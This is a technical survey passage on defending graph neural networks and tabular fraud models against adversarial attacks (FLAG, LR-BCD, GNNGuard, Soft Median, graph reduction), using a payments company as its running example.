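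On graphs, each prediction depends on a neighbourhood that grows with every round of message passing. If accounts have ten neighbours each and the model has three rounds, one prediction can involve $1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}111$ accounts. With a ten-step attack, the model processes these accounts eleven times to learn from a single label, ten times for the attack and once for the training update, which makes 12,221 in total. The company can't prepare the neighbourhoods in advance because the attack changes them. Training on the whole graph at once avoids processing shared neighbours repeatedly, but the graph and all the intermediate results have to fit in memory.

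### Collective classification: replacing the attack with a formula

Researchers avoided the inner attack altogether in an older type of relational model. Collective classification labels linked items jointly, so that the label of one account affects the labels of its neighbours. In an associative Markov network, each possible set of labels $y$ gets a score:

$$h(x, y) = \sum_i w^{y_i} \cdot x_i + \sum_{(i,j) \in E} w_e^{y_i}\,[\,y_i = y_j\,].$$

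The first sum measures how well each item's features $x_i$ fit its label. The second adds a nonnegative bonus for every link whose two ends share a label. The model outputs the set of labels with the highest total.

Suppose account A's features give 3 points to "fraud" and 2 to "honest", account B's give 1 and 4, and a transfer between them adds 2 points if their labels agree. Labelling both accounts honest scores $2 + 4 + 2 = 8$, while labelling A as fraud and B as honest scores $3 + 4 = 7$, so the model labels both honest. Without the transfer, it would have labelled A as fraud.

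Torkamani (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, trained such a model against an attacker who can change up to $D$ yes-or-no features anywhere in the network. The correct labels $\hat{y}$ should outscore every wrong labelling by at least the number of wrong labels, $\Delta(y, \hat{y})$, whatever the attacker does:

$$\min_{w \ge 0,\,\xi}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\xi \quad\text{where}\quad \xi \ge \max_{x,\,y}\big[h(x,y) - h(x,\hat{y}) + \Delta(y,\hat{y})\big].$$

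Here $\xi$ is the worst shortfall and $C$ sets how much it matters. The maximum covers every permitted change to the features and every labelling, far too many to list. Three steps remove it:

1. The score multiplies features by labels, and both can now vary. Torkamani replaces each product with a new variable that can't exceed either factor. If both factors are 0 or 1, the largest value it can take is their product.
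2. He lets features and labels take fractional values. The attack becomes a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently.
3. He replaces this maximisation with its dual, a minimisation with the same answer.

A small example shows how the last step works. An attacker can make two of three changes, which would do 5, 3 and 1 points of damage. He picks the first two and does 8. The defender can find this number without searching for the attack, by setting a price $\lambda$ per change and computing

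$$2\lambda + \max(5-\lambda, 0) + \max(3-\lambda, 0) + \max(1-\lambda, 0).$$

Every penalty gives an upper limit on the damage. A penalty of 4 gives a limit of 9, a penalty of 2 gives 8, and the best penalty gives the exact worst case. Since training also minimises, it can choose the penalty and the model's weights together. The whole task then becomes one convex quadratic program, so training can't get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest one. Torkamani proves that with two classes, allowing fractions doesn't change the answer, so the program finds the optimal weights.

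He tested the method on artificial networks of 100 nodes, on political blogs and on Reuters news articles. The attacker knew each model's weights, and the number of features it changed was at most 25% of the number in the data. The robust model clearly beat both an ordinary associative network and a robust model that ignored links. On the blogs, the ordinary network's error jumped once the attack had flipped enough labels to make the links misleading, and the network then did worse than a model without links. When the robust model was prepared for a 20% attack but none came, its error rose by less than 1% on the artificial networks and Reuters, and fell slightly on the blogs. The fall may reflect changes in the words that bloggers used, since the test data came from later in the month than the training data.

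Torkamani's attacker can't add or remove links. Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, filled this gap with the same three steps. A link's bonus now depends on the product of three choices (the two labels and whether the link survives), and the fractional solution may no longer correspond to a real attack. Training therefore minimises an upper bound on the worst case. For link deletions, the gap between the bound they reach and the true optimum is at most

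$$\frac{K+3}{K+4}\; C\,|E|\,\epsilon,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $|E|$ the number of links and $\epsilon$ the largest link bonus in the optimal model. With two classes and 1,000 links, the gap could be as large as $833\,C\epsilon$. A guarantee this loose is of little practical use on a big network, so the case for the method rests on its tests.

Those tests used four graphs of 852 to 1,192 nodes. Changing a small share of the links made the ordinary associative network less accurate than a linear model that ignored links, while the robust version stayed more accurate than both. The robust version was also almost unaffected by an attack on the training and test data that greatly reduced the accuracy of a GCN, even one with adversarial training. But that attack targeted GCNs, so the comparison probably overstates the robust version's advantage.

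Neither method suits a payments company. Torkamani's optimization program needs a variable for every combination of account, feature and label, which comes to 200 million for a million accounts with 100 features and two labels. Zhou and Vorobeychik let the attacker add links only between nodes with different labels. If 10,000 of those accounts belong to fraudsters, there are 9.9 billion such pairs. Both models assume that linked items tend to share a label, but fraudsters often receive payments from their victims.

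### FLAG: using every gradient twice

GNNs have no convenient dual, so training them adversarially requires running an attack. *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced FLAG, which reduces the computation enough to do this on large graphs. FLAG changes node features but not edges.

FLAG relies on the fact that a backward pass can compute gradients for the inputs and the weights together at almost no extra cost. PGD uses only the input gradients during its attack, then needs another pass for the weights. FLAG keeps the weight gradients from every attack step and applies their average:

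$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\tau}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X + \delta_t),\, y\big).$$

The first feature change, $\delta_1$, is random noise, and each later one moves a step further in the harmful direction. $M$ is the number of steps and $\tau$ is the learning rate. Kong and colleagues use three steps, so an update takes three pairs of forward and backward passes, whereas three-step PGD would take four. An earlier method, "free" adversarial training, takes as little computation but updates the weights after every step, so each feature change is computed for weights that the update has already replaced.

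An update with FLAG still takes three times as much computation as an ordinary one. Kong and colleagues offset this by training for fewer epochs (passes through the training data). On Products, the graph of 2.4 million goods, a GAT took 88 minutes to train normally and 91 minutes with the shortened FLAG training. The shortened training raised accuracy from 79.5% to 80.6%, and full-length FLAG training raised it to 81.8%. PGD with eight steps reached 81.0%, and free training reached 79.4%.

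All these figures are for unattacked data. FLAG is mainly a way to make models generalise better, and it doesn't always succeed. On a graph of proteins, it lowered the scores of two of the three models tested. Kong and colleagues suspect that FLAG helps when features are discrete, such as the presence of a word. When they made Cora's word features continuous by adding random noise, adversarial training began to reduce accuracy.

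Robustness to small feature changes gives little protection against new edges. Account A has a value of 0.6, the average of three risk scores. If an attack lowers each score by 0.03, A's value falls to 0.57 and A stays flagged. A €1 transfer to D adds a fourth score of 0 to the average, which lowers A's value to 0.45. To get the same result by changing features, an attacker would have to lower all three scores by 0.15. Training the model to withstand changes that large on every account would teach it to ignore real differences between customers.

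### When training rewards memorisation

Training against edge changes is harder to evaluate because a model that has seen the test nodes in training can achieve perfect robustness by memorising the clean graph. Gosch and colleagues also found one way this can happen by accident.

The cause is self-training, a common technique for graphs with few labels. A first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts labels for all the others. A second model then trains on both the true labels and these predictions. In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model learns the first model's predictions for them on the clean graph. It can later reproduce those predictions from each node's own features, even if the edges have changed.

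Gosch and colleagues demonstrated this on the citation graph Cora by combining self-training with an attack that could change as many edges as the graph contained. The resulting model had an accuracy of 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.4% after PR-BCD attacked it with the same budget. Such a small drop means that the model made little use of the citations. They also re-examined an adversarial training method from 2019 and found that self-training explained most of its apparent benefit. Without self-training, adversarial training sometimes made a GCN less robust.

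Inductive training removes this leak. If the payments company trains on accounts opened before July and tests on later ones, self-training is harmless because it predicts labels only for the older accounts.

### LR-BCD: a budget for every node

The training attack also needs a sensible budget. When Gosch and colleagues trained against PR-BCD, which limits only the total number of edge changes, their model learned to ignore most of the graph's structure. That is reasonable if any neighbour might be fake, but the point of using a GNN is to make use of that structure.

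Their alternative, LR-BCD, works like PR-BCD but adds the degree-relative budget described earlier, usually set at 50% of each node's edges. After each gradient step, it sorts the candidate edges by weight and accepts each one in turn if it fits within the total budget and the budgets of both its nodes.

Suppose the total budget is two edges, and the candidates are A–D with a weight of 0.9, A–E with 0.8 and B–E with 0.6. A has two contacts, so its budget is one, while B, D and E have four contacts each and a budget of two. Each edge in the final selection counts as one change. PR-BCD would favour A–D and A–E, whereas LR-BCD accepts A–D, skips A–E because A has no budget left, and accepts B–E. Sorting the candidates is quick, so LR-BCD needs about as much time and memory as PR-BCD.

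The limit on both nodes fits citation networks better than payments. If D had only one contact, its budget would be zero, and training would never include a €1 transfer to D, even though any account can receive one. New accounts, which fraudsters are likely to use, have few contacts, so they would rarely appear in the attacks. A payments company should probably limit only the sender's new contacts, as its specification already does.

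Gosch and colleagues also chose a more flexible model, GPRGNN. It computes an initial prediction $H$ from each node's own features, then combines predictions from different distances:

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, \hat{A}^k H\Big).$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix from the section on Nettack. The learned weight $\gamma_k$ sets the influence of nodes $k$ steps away, whereas a GCN has no such weights.

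In a simplified version, A's value could be half its own score and half the average over its neighbourhood: $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.75$. The transfer to D would lower this to 0.675, and A would stay flagged. Using only A's own score would make the transfer harmless, but the company would also lose any information the transfers contain.

The table shows results on Citeseer, a citation network, in the inductive setting. In the last two columns, the attack could change edges up to a budget of 25% of the number of edges the target nodes have. Adversarial training used a budget of 20%.

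| Model | Training | No attack | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN | Self-training and LR-BCD | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| Soft Median | Ordinary | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN | Self-training only | 73.7% | 63.7% | 57.6% |
| GPRGNN | Self-training and LR-BCD | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| GPRGNN | Self-training and PR-BCD | 72.6% | 68.5% | 64.3% |

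The best model lost 3.6 points of accuracy under LR-BCD, while the ordinary GCN lost 26.7. Adversarial training accounts for only part of this difference. Self-training alone raised GPRGNN's accuracy under LR-BCD by 12.9 points, and adding adversarial training raised it by another 6.4. Adding adversarial training to self-training gained 8.9 points on Cora ML and 2.4 on Cora. These figures are averages over three random splits, with standard errors of a few points, so the 2.4-point gain could be due to chance.

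Each model also did best against the type of attack it had trained on. This is a good reason to settle the attacker's budget before training, since a model is less well protected if it faces a different attacker from the one it trained against.

Gosch and colleagues also trained on ogbn-arxiv, a much larger citation network. Their training attacks ran for 20 steps, and they attacked the validation nodes after each update to decide when to stop training. An epoch still took only about ten seconds and used less than 20 GB of memory, whereas the 2019 method would have needed several terabytes. At that speed, the maximum of 3,000 epochs would take a little over eight hours.

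The attacker needed twice as many edge changes to push the trained model's accuracy below that of a network that ignores edges. All the training papers in this graph have labels, so self-training did not affect the result. GPRGNN's flexibility helped mostly against small attacks, and models with fixed weights for each distance sometimes did better against large ones.

Adversarial training worked on a larger graph in the Graph Robustness Benchmark, but the LR-BCD results are more convincing because Gosch and colleagues attacked each trained model directly.

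### Training on attacked tables

Adversarial training needs no special architecture for a neural network on a single table. However, the inner attack must satisfy the table's rules, or the model will train mainly against records that can't exist. CAPGD therefore seems a better choice than PGD, and its usual ten steps take a manageable amount of compute.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of model using data and trained models from TabularBench, a robustness benchmark for tables. The results below are for ordinary training and show each model's recall, the percentage of positive records it identified, before and after CAA. STG is a neural network that learns which columns to ignore, and the last two models are foundation models.

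| Model | Loans | Phishing addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| TabNet | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 5.5% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% → 5.6% | 93.6% → 8.3% | 75.5% → 46.0% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
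| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |

The choice of model strongly affects robustness even before adversarial training. On the loan data, STG identified slightly fewer positive records than TabNet without an attack, but under attack it identified 52.6% of them, compared with 0.3% for TabNet.

With adversarial training, STG's recall on the loans under attack was 81.5%, which is higher than the ordinary model's recall without an attack. Adversarial training must therefore have made STG more likely to label loans as positive. The 81.5% means little without the rate of false alarms, because a model that labelled every loan positive would have a recall of 100% under any attack and be useless to a lender.

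### Foundation models that read the training data as context

A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on many synthetic tables. The payments company would give it the records of a few thousand past customers with their labels, known as the context, along with the record of a new customer. The model then predicts the new customer's label without changing its weights. TabPFNv2 accepts up to 10,000 rows of context and 500 columns.

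Djilani and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker who knows the weights and the context but can change only the new record. They conclude that foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best conventional models. The foundation models were more vulnerable than STG but about as robust as XGBoost, which a company is more likely to be using already. They were less vulnerable than XGBoost on the phishing addresses and slightly more vulnerable on the intensive care data.

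Gradient attacks alone would have made TabICL look much more robust on the phishing data. Its recall was 82.9% under CAPGD but 20.2% under CAA, which adds MOEVA's search. Even 20.2% is probably too high, because the main test stopped the search at 100 generations, and increasing it from 50 to 200 more than halved both foundation models' recall on this dataset. More context helped only slightly on the phishing and intensive care data, and on the loan data TabPFNv2's recall under attack fell sharply as its context grew.

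Attacks also transferred between foundation models and conventional ones. On the loan data, records designed to fool the VIME network reduced TabPFNv2's recall to 9.9% and TabICL's to 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks did. In the other direction, records designed for TabICL cut XGBoost's recall on the intensive care data from 80.4% to 56.7% and the random forest's from 49.3% to 27.7%. The results varied widely, however, and records designed for STG left both foundation models with a recall of about 52% on the loan data.

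These findings matter for black-box attacks because a foundation model is an unusually convenient surrogate. A fraudster with some labelled records could supply them as context and skip training. On the intensive care data, a surrogate given a tenth of the target's context was almost as good as one given all of it. On the loan data, a different sample of 10,000 records worked better than the target's own. On the phishing data, having the exact context did help the attacker. Keeping the context secret is therefore unreliable protection, although an attacker still needs similar data.

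Djilani and colleagues tried two defences. Adversarial fine-tuning attacks some of the labelled records while the rest serve as context, then updates the weights as usual. It helped little. The other defence, adversarial in-context learning, leaves the weights alone and changes the context:

1. Divide the labelled records into several parts.
2. Set one part aside and use the others as context.
3. Attack the records in the part set aside, keeping each within the budget of its original.
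4. Put the attacked records into the context with their correct labels.
5. Repeat with the next part. After every part has had its turn, divide the records differently and start again, always attacking the clean originals.

If the company did this, its context might include a known fraudster's record, altered by an attack that raised the reported income just enough to fool the model. A new customer who inflated their income in the same way would then resemble a labelled example of fraud.

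In the formal version, the defender looks for the changes to the context, $\delta^*$, that minimise the loss after the attacker has chosen his own change, $\delta$:

$$\min_{\delta^*}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta \mid X_c + \delta^*,\, Y_c),\, y\big)\Big].$$

$X_c$ and $Y_c$ are the context records and their labels. The procedure only approximates this objective, because it fills the context with successful attacks, which may lower the loss, instead of searching for the rows that would lower it most.

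In the best reported case, recall on the loans under attack rose from 9.9% to 41.2%. This is a large gain for a method that changes no weights, and it held against attacks with a larger budget (0.5) than the defence had used (0.3). It is still well below the 81.5% recall of adversarially trained STG, and recall does not measure false alarms for either method. If the one-hot columns were unscaled, neither budget would be large enough to allow a change of category. A company whose customers can lie about their employment status would have to add category changes to the inner attack.

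### Choosing an inner attack, a budget and a stopping point

The table lists suggested starting points. The step counts come from the studies above, except for CAPGD's ten steps, which are its usual setting as an attack.

| Situation | Inner attack | Steps per update | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network on a table | CAPGD, with category swaps added | 10 | Separate limits for numerical changes and swaps, or prices |
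| Foundation model for tables | Attacks on context records | No update to the weights | The same limits as for other tables |
| GNN, attacker edits features | FLAG, with limits and the data's rules added | 3 | What the attacker can change on accounts he controls |
| GNN, attacker edits edges | LR-BCD | 20 | A total limit and one for each node |
| Small network with two classes that tend to cluster | Convex program | None | A number of features or links |

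Tree ensembles are missing because they have no gradients. A company could run MOEVA on a sample of records, add the successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels, retrain the ensemble and repeat. Each round would be slow, so new attacks would be added to the training data far less often than they are for a neural network.

If training is too slow, reducing the number of attack steps is usually safer than leaving some types of change out of the attack. Gosch and colleagues trained with 20 steps and tested with 500, so the training attack can be much weaker than the test attack. The attack budget should match what a real attacker could do. If it is too large, the model may learn to ignore its most useful data.

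Several results suggest that adversarial training has failed:

- **Longer attacks still work much better.** If accuracy falls sharply when the test uses more steps or adds a search, as it did for TabICL, the model has probably learned to resist only weak attacks.
- **An enormous budget does almost no damage.** A GNN that keeps its accuracy after an attack has changed as many edges as the graph contains is either ignoring the graph or repeating memorised labels.
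- **Accuracy is no better than without the graph.** The company should train a model on customer records alone for comparison. If the robust GNN can't beat it on clean data, the transfers are adding nothing.
- **Recall under attack exceeds the original model's clean recall.** The model may be flagging far more honest customers, so the company should check its false alarms before and after training.
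- **The same gain appears without the attack.** Self-training alone provided about two thirds of GPRGNN's improvement on Citeseer. A company that skips this comparison could pay for 20 attack steps per update when a much cheaper change would have done most of the work.

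## Defences that filter edges or limit a neighbour's influence

A company can defend a GNN by changing how the model uses edges, rather than changing the data it learns from, as adversarial training does. It can remove suspicious edges, either once before training or each time the model makes a prediction. RoHe's purifier, which discards neighbours that arrive through a hub, is a filter of this kind. Alternatively, the company can keep every edge but combine the neighbours so that a few of them can't dominate the result. Neither approach requires running an attack at every training update.

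### Removing edges between nodes with little in common

The most damaging attacks tend to link nodes with different features and labels, so the simplest filter compares the two ends of each edge. If $S_u$ and $S_v$ are the sets of words in two papers, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|S_u \cap S_v|}{|S_u \cup S_v|}.$$

If one paper contains "graph", "attack" and "robust" and another contains "attack" and "image", they share one of four distinct words, so their similarity is 0.25. The filter removes every edge between papers whose similarity is below a threshold, and the GNN trains on the remaining graph.

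Geisler and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01, which removes little except edges between papers with no words in common. This may explain why the filter barely helped in their tests. After PR-BCD changed 10% of the edges in Cora ML, a GCN was 66.7% accurate with the filter and 64.5% accurate without it. A higher threshold would remove more fake edges but also more genuine ones.

The filter needs memory only for the existing edges. Geisler and colleagues list its preparation time as quadratic in the number of nodes, but this seems avoidable, since the filter only has to compare pairs of nodes that are already linked.

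### Rebuilding the graph from its main patterns

A low-rank filter ignores features and looks for edges that don't fit the overall structure of the graph. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns, and keeps only the $r$ strongest:

$$A \approx \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ describe which nodes take part in it. A group of accounts that all pay one another forms one strong pattern, while a single fake edge between two groups contributes little to the strong patterns.

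Suppose a graph has two groups of three accounts, and every account is linked to itself and to the rest of its group. Two patterns describe this graph exactly. If an attacker adds one edge between the groups and the filter keeps two patterns, the fake edge's weight falls from 1 to 0.57, while the genuine edges keep weights of at least 0.97. With groups of ten, the fake edge's weight falls to 0.19.

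The filter also gives small weights, such as 0.21 in the smaller example, to pairs that have no edge. The rebuilt matrix is therefore dense and would take about 115 GB for ogbn-arxiv. The filter also discards real detail. With 50 patterns on Cora ML, it lowered accuracy on the clean graph from 82.7% to 78.1%, although it raised accuracy after the PR-BCD attack to 72.4%.

### GNNGuard: judging edges at every layer

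Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, moved the filter inside the GNN, so that it can use the model's own representations of the nodes. In each layer, GNNGuard does the following:

1. It computes the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ between the representations of the two nodes on each edge.
2. It turns these similarities into weights. If node $u$ has $N$ neighbours, all with similarities above 0, it gives itself a weight of $1/(N+1)$ and gives neighbour $v$
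$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{N}{N+1}.$$
3. A small learned function looks at the edge's weights in both directions, and GNNGuard removes the edge if the result is below a threshold.
4. It mixes the new weight with the one from the previous layer, so that the graph doesn't change too abruptly during training.

Suppose that, after account A's €1 transfer to D, the full customer records give A similarities of 0.9 with B, 0.8 with C and 0.1 with D. A's own weight is 0.25, and B, C and D get weights of 0.375, 0.333 and 0.042. A's value is then 0.54 instead of 0.45, so A stays flagged. But if the fraudster replaces D with an account that also has a risk score of 0 but a similarity of 0.9 with A, A's value falls to 0.44 and the flag disappears. Chen and colleagues' HAO exploits the same weakness by making fake nodes resemble their neighbours.

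GNNGuard's running time grows in proportion to the number of edges, as an ordinary GNN's does. Zhang and Zitnik tested it against poisoning by Nettack, which could change as many edges as the target had neighbours. On Cora, a GCN classified 25.0% of the targets correctly without a defence, 47.5% with the low-rank filter, 52.5% with the Jaccard filter and 70.5% with GNNGuard. On ogbn-arxiv, GNNGuard raised accuracy on the targets from 23.5% to 42.5%, but only to 35.0% when they turned off edge removal and kept only the weights.

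The GNNGuard researchers say their defence restores accuracy to about its level before the attack, which was 82.6% for a GCN on Cora. This comparison is too generous because 82.6% is the accuracy across nodes of all kinds, while the researchers chose 40 targets that the model had classified correctly. The right baseline for those targets is 100%. According to Geisler and colleagues, the ogbn-arxiv test used only a subset with 20% of the nodes and 6% of the edges, or about 34,000 nodes and 70,000 edges.

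### Pro-GNN: learning the graph and the model together

A filter that runs before training can't tell whether an edge was useful to the model, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, warns that it may remove normal edges by mistake. Pro-GNN, which *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020) introduced, tries to avoid this by treating the graph itself as something to learn. It looks for a graph with three properties that attacks tend to disturb:

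- **Low rank.** A few patterns describe most of the edges.
- **Sparsity.** Most pairs of nodes have no edge.
- **Feature smoothness.** Linked nodes have similar features.

Pro-GNN alternates between adjusting the graph and training the GNN on it. It is more likely to keep an edge that helps the GNN classify the labelled nodes, even if the edge looks unusual.

This defence needs much more computation than GNNGuard, because the graph changes throughout training and the defence has to repeat the low-rank step. Its memory use probably grows with the number of node pairs, as the low-rank filter's does. For a million accounts, one dense matrix with 4 bytes per pair takes 4 TB.

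### Graphs whose neighbours usually differ

Like collective classification, similarity filters rely on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. This assumption suits citation networks better than payment networks. A fraudster who receives money from 50 victims may have a new account and no salary, while the victims have old accounts and regular incomes. A similarity filter would remove the transfers that reveal the fraud.

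GNNGuard has a version for such graphs that compares nodes' positions instead of their features. It describes a node's position by counting how often the node occurs in small patterns such as triangles and stars. Zhang and Zitnik tested this version on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes, in which a node's class depended only on its position. Nettack cut a GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 38.5%, and GNNGuard raised it to 71.5%.

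This test doesn't show whether filtering works for fraud. This version still assumes linked nodes resemble each other in some way, but a fraudster with 50 incoming transfers has a very different position in the graph from a victim with five. The company should first check how many known frauds its model still finds on the clean graph after filtering.

### Soft Median

The alternative is to keep the edges and replace the average. Geisler and colleagues' Soft Median first takes the median of the neighbours' values separately for each feature, which gives a central point $\bar{x}$. It then takes a weighted average of the neighbours, with less weight for those further from this point:

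$$\mu(X) = \sum_v s_v x_v, \qquad s_v = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|\bar{x}-x_v\| / (T\sqrt{d})\big)}{\sum_u \exp\!\big(-\|\bar{x}-x_u\| / (T\sqrt{d})\big)}.$$

Here $x_v$ is the representation of neighbour $v$, $d$ is the number of features, and the temperature $T$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Suppose an account has four honest neighbours, in the sense that their links are genuine, with values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. An attacker adds a fifth. (The account's own value is left out to keep the arithmetic short.)

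| Fifth neighbour | Mean | Median | Soft Median, $T = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| −10 | −1.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the false neighbour's value, the fifth, is 0, the five distances from the median are 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The weights before scaling are 0.61, 1, 1, 0.61 and 0.05, so the false neighbour gets only 1.5% of the total. If its value is −10, which is possible inside a neural network but not for a risk score, its weight is practically zero.

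A higher temperature brings the Soft Median closer to the mean. At $T = 1$, a fifth value of 0 would lower the result to 0.52. If the temperature is too low, the model relies on very few neighbours, and both accuracy and robustness decrease. Geisler and colleagues suggest tuning an ordinary model first, then lowering the temperature until robustness stops improving or accuracy falls too far.

The earlier Soft Medoid compares every pair of neighbours, which takes about 50 million comparisons for a shop with 10,000 customers. The Soft Median compares each customer once with the central point.

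### What a breakdown point promises

The breakdown point is the smallest share of the inputs that an attacker must control to move the result as far as he likes:

$$\epsilon^* = \min_{1 \le m \le n}\Big\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{\tilde{X}_m} \|\mu(X) - \mu(\tilde{X}_m)\| = \infty\Big\},$$

where $\tilde{X}_m$ is the set of $n$ inputs after the attacker has replaced $m$ of them. The mean has a breakdown point of $1/n$, because one sufficiently extreme value can move it anywhere. Geisler and colleagues prove that the Soft Median's is $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, which approaches 0.5 as $n$ grows. This is the best possible value.

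A high breakdown point only prevents an attacker from moving the result without limit, and a small change may be enough for the attack. After the €1 transfer to D, the values that determine A's flag are 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0. Their mean, median and Soft Median are all 0.45, so A loses its flag even with the Soft Median, although only a quarter of the inputs are false.

Having more neighbours helps the defence, but an attacker can respond by using less extreme values. Suppose he adds three false neighbours to the four honest ones above, so that the false share is 3/7, still below the breakdown point of 4/7. If all three have a value of 0, the Soft Median at $T = 0.2$ is 0.53, and the account stays flagged at a threshold of 0.5. If they have a value of 0.3 instead, they get more weight, and the Soft Median falls to 0.49, below the threshold.

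### Transferred and direct attacks in 2021

When Geisler and colleagues published the Soft Median in 2021, they knew of no defence that worked on graphs much larger than PubMed. They combined the Soft Median with personalised PageRank, either by replacing each node's links with its 64 strongest PageRank connections or by using PPRGo. They say it would lose much of its robustness without PageRank.

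Their main test applied attacks built against an ordinary GCN to every model, and the appendix adds direct attacks on the Soft Median. The table shows accuracy on Cora ML after PR-BCD changed 10% of the edges.

| Model | No attack | Transferred attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7% | 64.5% | 63.5% |
| GCN with PageRank links | 84.2% | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| Soft Median with PageRank links | 82.4% | 75.2% | 69.0% |
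| Soft Median in PPRGo | 82.1% | 77.0% | Not reported |

The two figures for the GCN under attack come from separate experiments. The Soft Median's advantage over the GCN was 10.7 points under the transferred attack but 5.5 under the direct one, so about half of the apparent protection came from testing with an attack meant for another model. The direct attack needed a budget somewhere between 25% and 50% of the edges to push the Soft Median's accuracy below 60%, which is roughly the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. For the GCN, it needed about 10%.

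Direct global attacks weren't possible on the large graphs because computing gradients through PageRank for every node takes too much memory and time. On Products, PPRGo with the Soft Median kept 69.5% accuracy after a transferred attack on 10% of the edges, while a GCN kept 46.5%. Ordinary PPRGo kept 67.2%, so most of the improvement over the GCN came from PPRGo's architecture.

The attack on single nodes in Papers100M is better evidence because it was direct. With a budget of a quarter of the target's links, the Soft Median lowered the attack's success rate from about 90% to about 30%. It raised the attack's memory use only from 2.81 GB to 2.85 GB.

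The success rate was also 30% when the budget was as large as the target's number of links. The defence may be very strong, or the search may have got stuck because the Soft Median gives distant neighbours almost no weight and therefore almost no gradient for an attack to follow.

### Sampling, sparsification and coarsening

Companies often shrink a large graph to reduce the computation needed for training, which can also change the model's robustness. Sampling trains the model on small random parts of the graph. GraphSAINT, which uses sampling, was about as vulnerable as a GCN in Zhang and Zitnik's tests. Under Nettack, its accuracy was 22.5% on Cora, compared with 25.0% for the GCN, and 24.5% on ogbn-arxiv, compared with 23.5%. Sampling probably didn't help because it drops genuine and fake edges at the same rate. If half of a node's eight edges are fake, a random sample of four will contain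 two fakes on average.

Wu, Chow and colleagues (2024) studied two other methods in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction*. Sparsification permanently removes some edges, for example at random or because they connect dissimilar nodes. Coarsening merges groups of nodes into supernodes. Each supernode gets the average features of its members and their most common label.

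Researchers poisoned three graphs, the largest with about 20,000 nodes, by changing 5% of the edges, then reduced each graph and trained a model on the result. Sparsification largely undid the effect of Metattack, a poisoning method that uses gradients to account for how the model will retrain, but it did little against PGD and PR-BCD. They suggest this is because PGD changes the graph after training, when sparsification no longer applies. That can't fully explain the results of their poisoning tests, where the model trained on the altered graph.

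Coarsening made poisoning worse. In the worst case, average accuracy after Metattack was 61.7%, 16.4 points lower than without coarsening. Wu and colleagues found that coarsening merges dissimilar nodes joined by fake edges. Suppose it merges A, a known fraudster with a score of 0.9, with D and E, two honest customers with scores of 0. The supernode has a score of 0.3 and the label "honest", so the training data loses its only example of fraud. A filter can't remove the fake transfers afterwards, because they are inside the supernode.

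The effect of coarsening depends on the type of attack, since earlier research had found it effective against backdoors. When Wu and colleagues combined existing defences with sparsification, the defences worked as well as before or better, but coarsening weakened them. A payments company that needs a smaller graph should therefore prefer sparsification, provided its model still catches fraud on clean data afterwards.

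The same study also tested GNNGuard before any reduction. On CS, one of the larger graphs, GNNGuard raised accuracy after Metattack from 82.3% to 92.3% without lowering accuracy on clean data. On Cora, it raised accuracy after the attack only from 74.5% to 76.3%, and lowered clean accuracy from 84.1% to 80.6%.

### KCES: removing edges that make the data harder to learn

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, replaced similarity with an estimate of how much each edge complicates learning. KCES first averages every node's features with its neighbours', as a GNN would, and sorts the nodes into groups with K-means, a standard clustering method. These groups serve as provisional labels $y$, so KCES doesn't need to train a model. It then computes

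$$\text{GKC} = \frac{2\, y^{\top} H^{-1} y}{N}, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{x}_i^{\top}\tilde{x}_j\,\big(\pi - \arccos(\tilde{x}_i^{\top}\tilde{x}_j)\big)}{2\pi},$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes and $\tilde{x}_i$ holds the averaged features of node $i$, scaled to length 1. GKC is high when nodes with similar features have different labels. Under certain assumptions, Jia and colleagues prove that it helps to set an upper limit on a two-layer GNN's test error.

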